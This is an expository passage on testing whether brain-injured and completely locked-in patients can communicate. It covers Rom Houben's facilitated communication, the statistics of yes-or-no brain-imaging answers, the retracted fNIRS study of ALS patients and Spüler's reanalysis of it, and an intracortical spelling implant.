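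The helpers may have been sincere. Skeptical Inquirer describes an experiment by psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues in which helpers worked with healthy partners. Both wore headphones, but only the helpers heard the questions. The answers were still right more often than chance, and more often on easy questions than on hard ones. The helpers had supplied the answers and attributed their own movements to their partners.

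Houben's regular helper said the messages often contained information she did not have, and his mother believed this too. People can easily remember a few such surprising hits and forget the misses, whereas a planned test counts both.

For a long time, the regular helper also typed a refusal whenever Laureys asked for a test. KPBS quotes Laureys giving "You don't trust me" as an example. Each refusal looked like Houben's own decision, so the channel could never fail a test. When the new helper took over, the typed answer promptly changed to yes.

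SKEPP complained that anyone could have done the test in a few minutes. Dworschak wrote that a reliable result takes repeated trials over several weeks, because patients with severe brain injuries sleep a lot and do not always cooperate. I think both are right, since a single test can be done in minutes even if a reliable result takes weeks.

A few minutes of testing are enough to show that fluent messages come from the helper, but concluding that a patient cannot communicate at all takes far longer.

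The failed test did not settle whether Houben was aware. ABC News' *Words of Man Thought to be 'Vegetable' Were False* reported that his doctors still thought the vegetative diagnosis was wrong. Other channels had failed for physical reasons. He could press a switch with his right foot, but spasticity made it hard to release, and head spasms spoiled an attempt to scan him with fMRI.

Laureys also told Dworschak that another patient with a similar injury had typed 15 correct answers with a helper's support. Dworschak does not give the number of attempts, and Skeptical Inquirer reports that Laureys declined to provide details before publishing them. Nobody could name 15 objects out of 15 by luck, so a score like that would call for investigating whether the helper had any way of learning the answers.

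### Keeping the answer out of the decoding

The person analyzing a brain scan can influence the answer, much as Houben's helper did by holding his hand. The 2010 team guarded against this by keeping the correct answers from its analysts.

The order of the questions can also reveal the answers. If every session begins with the patient's real name, an analyst learns to expect "yes" first, so a computer should shuffle the questions. Recorded questions are safer than live ones, because a relative who knows that the patient's father is named Alexander may say "Alexander" more warmly than "Thomas".

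Researchers should also ask about each fact in two ways, one where the true answer is "yes" and one where it is "no", as the 2010 team did with the father's name. This identifies a patient who imagines tennis after every question.

Swapping the code between sessions can reveal an automatic reaction to a familiar name, which paired questions cannot detect. The possibility of such a reaction was one of the doubts about the EEG trial in the UK and Ireland. The table shows the possibilities for a patient whose father is called Alexander. In the last column, the decoder classifies the activity set off by the familiar name as tennis and the activity set off by the unfamiliar name as the house.

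| Question | Code | Correct response | Always imagines tennis | Automatic reaction to the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is he called Alexander? | Tennis = yes | Tennis | Right | Right |
| Is he called Thomas? | Tennis = yes | House | Wrong | Right |
| Is he called Alexander? | Tennis = no | House | Wrong | Wrong |
| Is he called Thomas? | Tennis = no | Tennis | Right | Wrong |

Only a patient who understands the question and uses the current code can get all four right. But a patient who forgets that the code has changed will produce the same results as the automatic reaction in the last column. It seems best to swap the code between days rather than between questions, and to repeat it before each scan.

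### Fixing the rules and counting every trial

The team also needs to decide beforehand how many questions it will ask, which brain regions and time window it will use, and what score will count as a pass. Making these choices after seeing the results makes it easier to pass by luck. Someone who guesses has a 3% chance of getting five questions out of five right. If the team asks ten questions and afterward reports the best stretch, the chance of finding five correct answers in a row is about 11%.

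The same thing happens across patients. If 20 patients each guess at five questions, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score. That patient's score would look impressive if it were reported without mentioning the other 19. A simple remedy is to test the successful patient again with new questions and count only the new answers.

Trials with no response need the same care. Suppose a patient guesses at ten questions and gets five right. If the researchers check the responses against the correct answers and then discard three wrong ones as too faint to count, the score becomes five out of seven. Analysts can avoid this particular bias by excluding trials without knowing the correct answers, but readers still need to know how many trials they excluded.

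Researchers should report how often a patient gives a readable answer separately from how often those answers are correct, because a single percentage can't show both. Suppose one patient gives readable answers to 10 of 20 questions, all correct, while another answers all 20 and gets 15 right. If a missing answer counts as a failure, the first patient scores 50% and the second 75%. Yet most doctors would prefer the first patient's channel for a serious question, because none of its readable answers so far has been wrong.

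Houben's typed refusals show why the plan also needs a limit on missing answers. A team could decide, for instance, that the channel has failed for the day if more than half of the trials give no response. The patient can still refuse, and may pass the test on another day, but nobody relies on the channel until then.

### What a perfect score shows

With the safeguards in place, the chance of answering n yes-or-no questions correctly by guessing is 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1 in 32 for Patient 23's five correct answers and 1 in 16 for the four correct answers of the man who counted words.

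Brain activity that is significant at the 0.001 level would appear in only about one scan in a thousand if the patient were doing nothing. A scan with such activity therefore probably shows a response, but the response may still be the wrong answer. A patient with vivid imagery who misunderstands every question could produce five highly significant scans and only two or three correct answers.

The 1 in 32 chance applies only to someone who uses the code but picks answers at random. With a patient who is doing nothing, the analysts would first have to mistake noise for a response. If they did so in 5% of blank scans, and half of these false responses happened to match the right answer, five correct answers in five scans would occur about once in 100 million attempts. Head movements in time with the cues could make false responses much more common, so the exact figure means little. Still, a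 short perfect score can be strong evidence that someone is trying to answer even when it is weak evidence that the answers are reliable.

To measure reliability, we can ask how inaccurate a channel could be and still produce the observed score reasonably often. If each answer has a probability p of being right, independently of the others, n correct answers in a row have a probability of pⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

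p = 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% lower bound on accuracy, meaning that any less accurate channel would produce such a perfect run less than 5% of the time.

| Correct answers in a row | Chance by guessing | Lower bound on accuracy | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 47% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 55% | 25 minutes |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 61% | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 74% | 50 minutes |
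| 20 | about 1 in a million | 86% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 29 | about 1 in 537 million | just over 90% | 2 hours 25 minutes |

A channel barely better than tossing a coin could still produce five correct answers. Ruling out an accuracy of 90% or less takes 29 correct answers in a row, or 46 questions if one answer is wrong. Asking 46 questions takes nearly four hours of scanning, and the time in the table leaves out localizer scans and breaks. No patient has come close to answering this many questions in a scanner.

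The bedside standard of six correct answers out of six isn't much stricter, with a lower bound of 61%. But a patient who nods or speaks keeps doing so after the examination, and staff soon notice if the answers stop making sense. Staff can't make these everyday checks on a patient who can answer only in a scanner.

The lower bound is deliberately pessimistic. If we start by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the chance that the next answer is right after n correct answers in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, and it gives 86% after five correct answers. That is a fair best guess, but a doctor deciding whether to act on an answer also needs to know how much lower the true accuracy might be.

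Researchers can spread the questions over several days, which is easier on the patient and shows whether the channel works on more than one day. Faster methods also help. In the large EEG trial in the UK and Ireland, a single run of about ten minutes contained 48 questions. If a patient answered 36 of them correctly, the lower bound on accuracy would be a little over 60%, higher than after five scans with every answer correct. This would require a decoder that could read the answers without first being trained on the correct ones, and the trial did not have one.

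All these calculations assume that errors are independent and that the team has counted every trial correctly. A later paper claimed that completely locked-in patients had answered questions through fNIRS, but its statistics were flawed and it has since been retracted.

### How far to believe one decoded answer

Even a well-measured accuracy is not the probability that a particular answer is right. That also depends on how likely the answer was before anyone asked. Let π be the prior probability that the patient means "yes". Let s be the chance that the channel reports "yes" when the patient means "yes", and t the chance that it reports "no" when the patient means "no". Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a decoded "yes" is correct:

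P(means yes | decoded yes) = πs / [πs + (1 − π)(1 − t)]

The top line is the probability of a true "yes", and the bottom line adds the probability of a false "yes". For a channel that is 90% accurate in both directions, the results are:

| Probability of "yes" before asking | After one decoded "yes" | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% |

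A surprising answer therefore needs repeating more than an expected one. The figures in the last column are correct only if the two errors are independent, and a patient who misunderstood the question will probably give the same wrong answer again. Asking the reverse question the second time ("Are you comfortable?" after "Are you in pain?") at least identifies a patient who says "yes" to everything.

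The prior is a matter of judgment. When the question is about a patient's wishes, it may come from relatives, and if their belief is firm enough, it could outweigh any answer the patient gives. Researchers can keep that belief out of the result by reporting s and t and leaving the prior to whoever has to decide. They should report s and t separately because the two can differ widely, as they did in the Maastricht fNIRS study with an active "no". There, a decoded "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by only 1.7, while a decoded "no" triples the odds of "no".

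The same rule shows the risk of using rest to mean "no". Suppose the measurement is perfect but the patient drifts off in 20% of scans, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Every decoded "yes" is then right, but one in six decoded "no" answers comes from a patient who would have answered "yes". If the question is whether the patient is in pain, these errors leave pain untreated.

### Whether accuracy carries over

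Known-answer questions test every step of the channel that an answer about pain depends on, except how the patient arrives at the answer. Unlike a father's name, pain may come and go, and the patient has to decide whether it is bad enough to count.

Pain could also make the channel less accurate, because someone who is hurting may find it harder to imagine tennis for half a minute. A channel tested while the patient was comfortable could therefore become less reliable when the true answer to "Are you in pain?" is "yes". If "no" required its own mental task and a lack of response were scored separately, many of these failures would at least be recorded as no response instead of a false "no".

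Researchers can narrow the gap by making the known-answer questions more like questions about pain. They could move from names to the patient's present surroundings, and then to sensations, such as which hand someone is touching or whether a cloth on the skin is warm or cold. If accuracy stays high across all of these, it is more plausible that it will stay high for pain. If it drops at each step, accuracy on names is a poor guide to accuracy on pain.

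Drifting alertness is easier to deal with, because researchers can ask known-answer questions before and after the one they can't check. If a patient is alert half of the time, answering with 95% accuracy, and drowsy the other half, answering no better than chance, overall accuracy is about 73%. If the patient correctly answers the questions just before and just after the uncheckable one, the chance that the patient was alert rises to 78%, and the expected accuracy of the answer in between rises to 85%. Two correct answers on each side raise it to 92%, but getting a single usable answer this way takes 25 minutes of scanning. The method only works if alertness changes slowly enough for the patient to stay in the same state throughout.

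Motives are harder to test, because good scores on factual questions don't show that a patient will answer other questions truthfully. A patient has little reason to lie about a father's name, but might deny being in pain to spare a daughter who is in the room, or say "yes" because the doctor seems to expect it. The patient might also prefer not to discuss the matter. Asking in private and offering a way to decline would help, as they do with people who can speak.

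The case of the man with Guillain-Barré syndrome is the closest thing to a direct test of whether accuracy carries over. His decoded answers about pain and safety both matched what he then signaled with his eyes, but two matches would occur by chance a quarter of the time. He also had no brain injury, although Abdalmalak and colleagues still worried about his mental state because about a third of people with the disease show some abnormality in mental state. The eye movements checked only whether the sensors had read his answers correctly, since he would have answered "no" both times if he had chosen to hide his pain.

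In the Maastricht experiment with four options, the computer correctly decoded nearly every answer from healthy volunteers, although most of the questions were about preferences. This suggests that the type of question makes little difference to decoding in healthy people, but it does not show that a patient with a brain injury can judge a sensation as reliably as he can recall a name.

Researchers could gather the missing evidence from patients who can still communicate by gesturing or moving their eyes. These patients would answer a few dozen questions, half factual and half about how they feel, first through brain imaging and then in their usual way. If the two sets of answers disagreed no more often about feelings than about facts, researchers would have better grounds for trusting the channel with patients who have no other way to communicate.

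## The retracted claim of communication with completely locked-in ALS patients

Completely locked-in patients cannot take part in a comparison like that, because they have no gesture or eye movement to check a decoded answer against. Researchers can therefore test a communication channel for them only with questions whose answers are already known. In people with ALS, the eye muscles are usually the last to fail. Until then, many patients spell out messages with an eye tracker, which follows their gaze with a camera. Afterward they lie still, on a ventilator and a feeding tube, with their eyes mostly closed. According to *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* (Birbaumer, 2024), their sight also deteriorates, because eyes that cannot blink dry out. Séguin and colleagues point out that complete paralysis of the eyes also prevents doctors from detecting consciousness.

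### The idea that intention fades

In 1999 Niels Birbaumer's group at the University of Tübingen showed that a locked-in patient could communicate through EEG. Similar systems later worked for other locked-in patients but kept failing for completely locked-in ones. *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis* (Kübler and Birbaumer, 2008) pooled results from 29 people with ALS and six with other severe neurological diseases who had trained with a brain-computer interface at different stages of paralysis. Kübler and Birbaumer suggested that goal-directed thinking might die out in complete paralysis.

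The idea comes from what psychologists call extinction, in which an animal that gets food by pressing a lever eventually stops pressing if the food stops coming. A completely paralyzed person's intentions never have any effect, so perhaps the person gradually stops forming them. Birbaumer's group also cited experiments on rats paralyzed with the drug curare. Early reports said these rats could learn to control internal functions for a reward, but later researchers could not reproduce this. One patient with electrodes on the surface of the brain also failed to communicate through them after becoming completely locked in.

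This is weak evidence, and the group itself called the theory "highly speculative". Disrupted sleep is a simpler explanation. The review *Optical brain imaging and its application to neurofeedback* describes brain recordings in which the complete locked-in state had broken up deep sleep and disturbed the daily rhythm. A patient who dozes on and off all day will fail many tests, regardless of any change in his or her intentions.

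### Thinking "yes" to a spoken statement

If deliberate effort was the problem, a method that required less of it might work. In 2014 Gallegos-Ayala and colleagues, working with Birbaumer, reported that a completely locked-in woman had answered questions through fNIRS. She became patient F in a larger study, *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017). The team had first tried EEG with her for several months, but the results were no better than chance.

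Each patient wore a cap with eight light sources and eight detectors over the front and middle of the head, which gave 20 measuring channels. The patient heard a statement in the voice of a relative or caregiver, such as "You were born in Berlin", and then thought "ja, ja" or "nein, nein" for 15 seconds. The researchers told patients not to picture the word or imagine its sound. They hoped that a true or false statement about something familiar would prompt the answer almost automatically, much as people nod in conversation.

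A session had 20 statements and took nine minutes. There were three kinds:

1. **Training sessions** used ten true statements and ten matching false ones. Afterward a classifier, a program that learns to sort measurements into groups, looked for differences in blood oxygen between the two.
2. **Feedback sessions** used more statements with known answers, but now the computer announced after each one whether it had recognized a "yes" or a "no". The team went on to these after several successful training sessions.
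3. **Open-question sessions** applied the trained classifier to statements that only the patient could confirm, such as "You have back pain".

Thinking "yes" or "no" is simpler than imagining tennis or a house, but it does not use two tasks known to activate different brain regions. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledged that they had no plausible physiological explanation for why the two thoughts should change blood oxygen differently. The Society for fNIRS said that the responses mostly did not resemble the usual rise and fall in blood oxygen during a task.

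"Yes" also always corresponded to a true statement, as in the later EEG trial in the UK and Ireland. A working classifier might therefore have detected an automatic reaction to hearing something true. This reaction could still be informative, but a patient could not use it to refuse a question or keep an answer private.

### The four patients and their reported answers

Patients F and G were women aged 68 and 76, B was a man aged 61, and W was a woman aged 24 whose ALS had progressed unusually fast. The team described W as being on the verge of the completely locked-in state. Relatives had lost reliable contact with F in 2010 and with the others between August 2014 and January 2015. In the table, a day "passed" if the classifier's accuracy exceeded a threshold meant to rule out guessing.

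| | Patient F | Patient G | Patient B | Patient W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sessions | 51 | 51 | 40 | 16 |
| Feedback sessions | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Open-question sessions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Feedback and open-question days that passed | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Average accuracy on the days that passed | 78.6% | 78.8% | 75.8% | 70.0% |

The widely reported accuracy of over 70% comes from the last row, which leaves out every day that failed to reach the threshold. On a day with 20 questions the threshold was 70%, so the average of the passing days could hardly have been lower. Random guessing would get at least 14 of 20 right on about 6% of such days, with an average of about 72% on those days.

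The excluded days contained 220 of the 560 feedback and open questions. If half the answers on those days were right, the overall accuracy would be about two-thirds, which is still better than guessing. Guessing would almost never produce ten passing days out of 14, so the number of passing days was much stronger evidence than the average, provided that the scores were sound.

The study's own figures gave reason to doubt its claim. The researchers also applied a classifier to recordings of eye movements, and it passed on 25 of the 49 training days, when two or three would be expected by chance. Yet they reported that eye movements did not differ significantly between true and false statements. Perhaps some patients could still move their eyes usefully, in which case they were not completely locked in. Or perhaps the scoring was too lenient, which would cast doubt on the fNIRS scores as well.

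The open questions drew the most attention. Patients F, G and B repeatedly answered "yes" to statements about having a good quality of life. The team did not ask W such questions because her accuracy was low, which they and her parents attributed to her emotional state. Popular Science's *Device reads brain activity to help locked-in people communicate* nevertheless reported that four people had said they were happy. The same article quoted Steven Laureys, of the 2010 study, calling the work a great proof of principle. Birbaumer told PsyPost (2017) that the results overturned his theory about these patients. He told PLOS, the journal's publisher, that he hoped more patients would "decide for life" when they needed a ventilator. Many people with ALS refuse one and die, so a false report that completely locked-in patients are happy could affect an irreversible decision.

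Nobody could check the answers to the open questions directly, so the team judged them by whether they were plausible, stayed the same over time, matched relatives' views and agreed with each other. Relatives' views are a poor standard because an answer then counts as correct when it matches what the family already believes. Agreement between answers can also mislead. The team compared "I love to live" with "I rarely feel sad", but a classifier that always output "yes" would give the same two answers as a happy person.

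As another safeguard, Chaudhary and colleagues repeated questions and considered an answer sufficiently certain if the patient gave it seven times out of ten over a long period. But a coin tossed ten times has about a one-in-three chance of landing on the same side at least seven times.

### Where the difference between "yes" and "no" came from

Martin Spüler, a computer scientist then at Tübingen, reanalyzed the measurements the team had made public in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019). He found an error in how the team had tested whether blood oxygen differed after true and false statements.

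The team used a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with how much the individual measurements vary. The more the measurements vary, the larger the difference must be to be convincing. The relevant variation here was between statements and between sessions, because the question was whether "yes" would look different from "no" the next time the patient answered.

According to Spüler, the team averaged over all statements and then over all sessions before running the test. This left one "yes" value and one "no" value for each of the 20 channels, so the only remaining variation was between channels. But the channels were on the same head and largely recorded the same changes in blood flow. If the "yes" average happened to be slightly higher on one channel, it would probably be higher on most of the others too, and the test would treat each channel as independent evidence.

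Someone could make the same mistake by measuring one Dutch person and one Belgian with 20 tape measures each. Each person's 20 measurements would be almost identical, and a t-test would find a highly significant difference in height. The difference between those two people would be real, but it wouldn't show whether the Dutch are taller than Belgians.

When Spüler averaged over the channels first and kept the variation between sessions, the difference was not significant for any of the four patients.

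### Shuffling the labels

Spüler demonstrated the error with a permutation test, which measures how often a result at least as large as the original would appear by chance. Suppose a patient hears ten true and ten false statements, and blood oxygen is on average 0.3 units higher after the true ones. A computer keeps the 20 measurements but randomly shuffles the labels "true" and "false" among them, then recalculates the difference, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. If only eight shuffles produce a difference of 0.3 or more, the original result would rarely occur by chance (p is about 0.008), but if 300 do, it is very weak evidence that the patient responded differently to true and false statements.

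Shuffling the labels can also test a statistical procedure. Shuffled labels have no connection to what the patient heard, so a sound procedure should rarely find a significant difference between them. Spüler shuffled the labels in patient B's data ten times, and the team's analysis found significant differences every time. The analysis tested 93 points in time with a cutoff of p < 0.0005, so a sound procedure would have found a significant difference in fewer than one shuffle in 20.

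The significant difference between "yes" and "no" in the 2017 study therefore provided no evidence of a real difference. One could still have existed, because a faulty test can give a positive result whether or not there is a difference. Spüler looked for a real difference in two other ways.

He first compared true and false statements separately on every channel at every point in time, as he describes in *Appendix to “No Evidence for Communication in the Complete Locked-in State”*, written for an early version of his critique. That made 1,860 tests for each patient, of which about 93 would fall below the usual cutoff of 0.05 by chance. Correcting for the number of tests lowered the cutoff to 0.000027. This correction is stricter than necessary when channels resemble each other, but the lowest p-value for any patient was 0.0026, nearly 100 times the corrected cutoff.

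He then trained a classifier on nine-tenths of each day's data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing. Its accuracy averaged 49.4% and was not significantly better than chance on any of the 42 days. The early appendix lists patient W's 20 sessions individually instead of by day. Two of those sessions passed the significance threshold, but chance alone would produce two or three such results among the 56 listed there.

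Spüler could not explain how the team had obtained more than 70% during the visits. The 2017 paper did not give all the settings of its classifier, so he could not reproduce it exactly. He also had only 28 of patient F's 58 sessions. The team uploaded the rest later, with a *Correction* by Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues (2018). The missing sessions might have changed her result, but they could not have changed those of the other three patients.

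### The authors' reply

Chaudhary, Pathak and Birbaumer (2019) defended their results in a formal response in the same journal, PLOS Biology. They argued against averaging channels placed over such different parts of the brain, and said they had shown all 20 separately. Spüler had made the same point about averaging, and his 1,860 tests treated each channel separately. The objection to the original test was that it treated similarity between channels as evidence about "yes" and "no". The response does not explain why shuffled labels gave significant results.

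Their second argument was that only sessions in which a patient was alert should be used to train the classifier, and that Spüler had mixed in periods of unresponsiveness. This is reasonable in principle, because a classifier trained on a sleeping patient would learn nothing useful. But researchers have to identify the alert sessions by something other than the accuracy of the answers, such as a fixed limit on slow EEG waves, or they will be selecting lucky sessions. The team had already started sessions only when the EEG showed no large slow waves. In 2017 they had also written that they excluded no sessions from the analysis, as proof that they had not picked the successful ones, which is hard to reconcile with their later argument that only some sessions should count.

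Finally, they argued that different classifiers naturally give different results, and showed that the accuracy for patient B changed when they analyzed the data in three ways, including Spüler's. Scherer (2019), in *Thought-based interaction*, an independent commentary in the same issue, agreed that different classifier settings were probably a main reason for the disagreement. But this does not favor the higher score, since the best of several methods can look better than chance even on noise. They could have settled the matter by shuffling the labels, trying all three methods on the shuffled data and checking how often the best accuracy was at least as high as their own. As another safeguard, Scherer recommends choosing and training a method on the earlier sessions and testing it only on later ones.

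### An EEG claim with ten questions per patient

Spüler's critique also covered mindBEAGLE, the EEG system with vibrating devices on the wrists. Guger and colleagues had reported in 2017 that it let completely locked-in patients communicate. They had asked nine patients, two of them completely locked in, ten questions each, and all nine scored at least 70%.

Ten questions are too few to show that any one patient can communicate. A person guessing gets at least eight out of ten right about 5.5% of the time, so a patient would need nine correct answers to meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Three of the nine patients did, but none of their results remained significant after Spüler corrected for having tested nine people.

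Spüler's criticism holds for each individual, but it may understate the evidence from the group. Nine people guessing would almost never all score at least seven out of ten, so some of these patients were probably answering. But seven of them still had some eye movement. Three completely locked-in patients took part in the wider study, and if each had guessed the answers to ten questions, at least two would have scored seven or more about 8% of the time. Unlike the fNIRS data, these results do not suggest that the method failed. A channel that was right 80% of the time would score nine or more in only 38% of ten-question tests, so Spüler's suggestion to ask more questions was sensible.

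### The misconduct findings

Spüler had reported his concerns as possible misconduct in April 2018, a year before his critique appeared. In June 2019 a University of Tübingen commission found misconduct by Birbaumer and by Ujwal Chaudhary, the first author. Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer* lists the commission's concerns, in a machine translation, as selective use of data, missing data, failure to disclose data and computer scripts, and possible corruption of the data through incorrect analysis.

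The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded some of the work, ran its own investigation. Two more people came forward during it, and according to Scientific American's *Prominent German Neuroscientist Committed Misconduct in “Brain Reading” Research*, an independent expert confirmed Spüler's findings. In September 2019 the foundation announced its decision in *Scientific Misconduct* (2019). It had found three misrepresentations in the 2017 paper:

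- The researchers had not filmed all of the examinations, although the paper said that they had.
- They had analyzed the data of individual patients only in summary form, which gave a false impression of how much data there was.
- They had left out a large amount of data from all the patients without making this sufficiently clear.

The investigators found another misrepresentation in the data published with the 2019 response. In an e-mail to Nature, Birbaumer wrote that the team had often interrupted filming to care for the patients, such as by suctioning saliva, and had declared the affected data unusable. He said he stood by the studies.

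The DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants and from reviewing for it for five years, and Chaudhary for three. It also demanded back the part of Birbaumer's funding directly related to the two publications and asked both men to retract them, but they did not. PLOS Biology first attached an *Expression of Concern* (2019) warning that the data and conclusions might be unreliable. On December 16, 2019, its editors published a *Retraction* (2019) of the original paper and a second *Retraction* (2019) of the response. The authors declined to sign either notice and said they would challenge the findings in court.

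These decisions concerned how the researchers had handled and reported their data. The DFG explicitly took no position on whether completely locked-in patients can communicate through fNIRS. The scientific case against the study rests on Spüler's analysis, which does not depend on the misconduct findings and which anyone can repeat with the public data.

Birbaumer sued the foundation in 2020, and the two sides settled in 2022. In their agreed statement (DFG, 2022), both accepted that the foundation had conducted its procedure properly and according to its rules. The sanctions on Birbaumer would end on January 1, 2023, more than a year and a half early. The court did not make a final review of the facts or a final ruling on the allegations, and each side kept its own view of them.

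The settlement came as Birbaumer and colleagues published *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, which reports that another man spelled out messages using electrodes implanted in his brain. Some coverage presented the two events as Birbaumer's rehabilitation. He told the news site STAT that he had won the case and that the retraction would have to be lifted. The DFG replied that this was untrue, since the case was still pending when he said it. The agreed statement does not require the journal to restore the papers.

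Birbaumer still describes patient F's fNIRS answers as reliable over many years, citing the 2014 report. Spüler doubts that report too because it involved the same patient and the same approach. Birbaumer also argues that this work depends on close trust between researchers and families and that a "neutral-objective" attitude prevents it from succeeding. Trust may well matter to a patient during hours of testing, but a permutation test can be done afterward by shuffling the labels on a computer, so it need not disturb the researchers' relationship with the family.

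### Whether the patients were aware

The patients may still have been aware, even though these data do not show communication. Spüler suggested that their minds might have been impaired, which could explain why every attempt at communication had failed. Their strongest EEG rhythms ran at about 6 to 8 cycles per second, slower than is usual in an awake adult. Chaudhary and colleagues replied that a ventilator alone could slow the rhythms, because air no longer passes through the nose, and nasal breathing normally helps drive faster brain activity. They also warned that treating slow rhythms as a sign of unconsciousness could lead to dangerous misdiagnoses. That warning seems right even if their explanation is wrong, since slow rhythms can have several causes, including drowsiness.

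A more ordinary explanation is that silently thinking "yes" may not produce a pattern that fNIRS can tell apart from "no" in anybody. The 2017 study included no healthy volunteers. The paper cites an earlier EEG study in which 14 healthy people did a very similar listening task, and their two answers were also hard to tell apart. If alert, healthy people cannot communicate with a method, we cannot infer anything about a patient's mind from the patient's failure with it.

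The retraction also removed the evidence against Birbaumer's old theory, but it did not support the theory. The same 49.4% result could come from a patient who has stopped forming intentions, one who is asleep, or one who is thinking "yes" as hard as possible.

The reports that these patients were happy are now also unsupported, but that is no reason to think they were unhappy. Birbaumer writes that people with ALS whose families care for them at home generally rate their quality of life as good while they can still move their eyes. The open questions were supposed to find out whether that changes once they lose all eye movement.

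## Later attempts with completely locked-in patients: implants and EEG

In March 2019, three months before the University of Tübingen found misconduct in the fNIRS work, surgeons implanted electrodes in the brain of another of Birbaumer's patients. These electrodes can record a few nerve cells firing, so a patient might produce a readable signal by changing the activity of far fewer cells than EEG requires.

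The patient was a man in his thirties with ALS. He used an eye tracker until August 2017, when he could no longer hold his gaze still. His family then spelled with him by watching for small eye movements. Later, the researchers used electrodes around his eyes to detect movements too faint to see. That method last worked in February 2019. According to *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, he had agreed to the operation while he could still answer with his eyes. His wife and sister gave written permission, and a judge visited him before approving the operation.

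### Learning to control a tone

The surgeons placed two small 64-electrode grids on the left side of his brain. One went into the area that controls the hand and the other into the supplementary motor area, the region that imagining tennis activates. For nearly three months he could not communicate through them. He tried the eye movements he had used before, then moving or imagining moving his hand, tongue and feet, but none gave a consistent signal.

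On day 86 the team played him a tone whose pitch followed the firing rate of a few of his nerve cells, and he had to match it to a high or low target. He changed the pitch on his first attempt and matched a target 12 days later. In scanner studies, researchers choose a mental act and look for its signal, but here the patient had to find a mental act that changed a signal the team had chosen.

It is not clear how he moved the tone. According to the New York Times' *Brain implant allows fully paralyzed patient to communicate* (2022), he answered "Eye movement" when the team asked him. But *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (Silvoni, Occhigrossi et al., 2024) calls his strategy unknown, although Birbaumer, a member of that team, is a coauthor. If he did imagine moving his eyes, the feedback may have been what made this work, since eye movements had given no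 usable signal the day after the operation.

Each session day began with a test of about 20 target tones, half high and half low. The team usually went on to spelling only if he matched at least 80% of them. In the test rounds just before spelling, he matched 4,936 of 5,700 targets (86.6%), an average somewhat inflated by that selection. But someone guessing would match 16 or more of 20 targets only about 0.6% of the time, or about seven times in the 1,176 rounds he completed. He reached that score more than 200 times, counting only the rounds just before spelling. No other yes-or-no channel for a completely locked-in patient has passed a test this long.

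### Spelling with yes and no

To spell, the man listened to a synthesized voice that offered groups of letters, each named after a color, and then the letters in the group he had chosen. He accepted an option by holding the tone high for about half a second and rejected it by holding the tone low. To choose "A", he accepted the yellow group, rejected "E" and accepted "A".

Letters in later groups took more decisions. If each decision is right 90% of the time, a letter that needs five of them comes out right only 59% of the time, so a patient can pass the tone test and still spell badly. On his first three days with the speller, the man correctly copied his own name, his son's and his wife's. After that, the results varied greatly from day to day:

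| Result of the day | Days | Share of all 135 days |
|---|---|---|
| Did not pass the tone test, so did not spell | 28 | 21% |
| Spelled, but nothing intelligible | 63 | 47% |
| Spelled something intelligible | 44 | 33% |

On the 44 good days, he spelled for about two hours and produced 131 characters on average, or roughly one a minute. His rate was 5.2 bits a minute, about 26 times that of a scanner used to get one error-free yes-or-no answer every five minutes.

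Most of his messages were about his care. He asked for socks but no shirt at night, for gel on his eyes more often and for his head to be higher when visitors came. He wanted goulash soup and beer through his feeding tube and an album by the band Tool played loud, and he invited his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him. He also asked the researchers, in English, why they couldn't leave the system on.

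### Why a sentence is stronger evidence than a "yes"

A decoded "yes" to "I love to live" could mean that the patient agreed, that the decoder is biased toward "yes", or that the signal is noise. A spelled request for socks is stronger evidence of communication, because noise would hardly ever produce one.

The speller had 30 options, including a space and a delete command. If noise made every option equally likely, a particular five-letter word would appear about once in 24 million attempts. Even if readers would accept any of 10,000 five-letter words, one of them would appear only about once in 2,400 attempts, and four in a row about once in 35 trillion.

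Tolerating misspellings weakens this evidence considerably. If readers also accept any word with one wrong letter, noise could pass for a single word as often as once in 17 attempts, and for four words as often as once in 77,000. Three of the study's authors rated the messages, and they counted a misspelled phrase as intelligible if the family or an experimenter agreed on its meaning. For instance, they read "kop?f immerlqz gerad" as "head always straight". The speller could also offer whole words, which would make noise look more like language. It would have been better to give the raw text to German speakers who knew nothing about the man.

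The longer messages leave much less room for doubt, because even a generous reader could not find such messages in noise. One request, for curry with potatoes and then several other dishes, runs to more than 100 letters with only small mistakes.

Someone other than the man could still have written the sentences. Rom Houben's typed sentences were also coherent, but his helper was writing them. Here, a computer chose the letters from the recordings, and nobody guided the man's hand. The researchers adjusted the settings during the day, but to write a message that way, they would have had to steer one yes-or-no decision after another. The test that exposed Houben's helper would also work here. A relative could tell the man a word while the researchers were out of the room, and he could then spell it for them.

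Researchers can also add interpretation after a patient has spelled a message. On day 107 the man thanked "niels und seine birbaumer", which the 2022 paper translates as "Niels and his birbaumer". Silvoni and colleagues instead have him thanking "Birbäumchen", a nickname for Birbaumer that he may have meant but did not spell, and cite this as evidence of his memory.

They also argue that his sentences show working memory, language comprehension and planning, and the sentences are much stronger evidence of this than yes-or-no answers could be. To ask whether he could come along to the next day's barbecue, he had to remember the plan, want something and keep the wish in mind through dozens of decisions. Yes-or-no answers reveal little about what a patient thinks about unprompted, because he never has to raise a subject himself.

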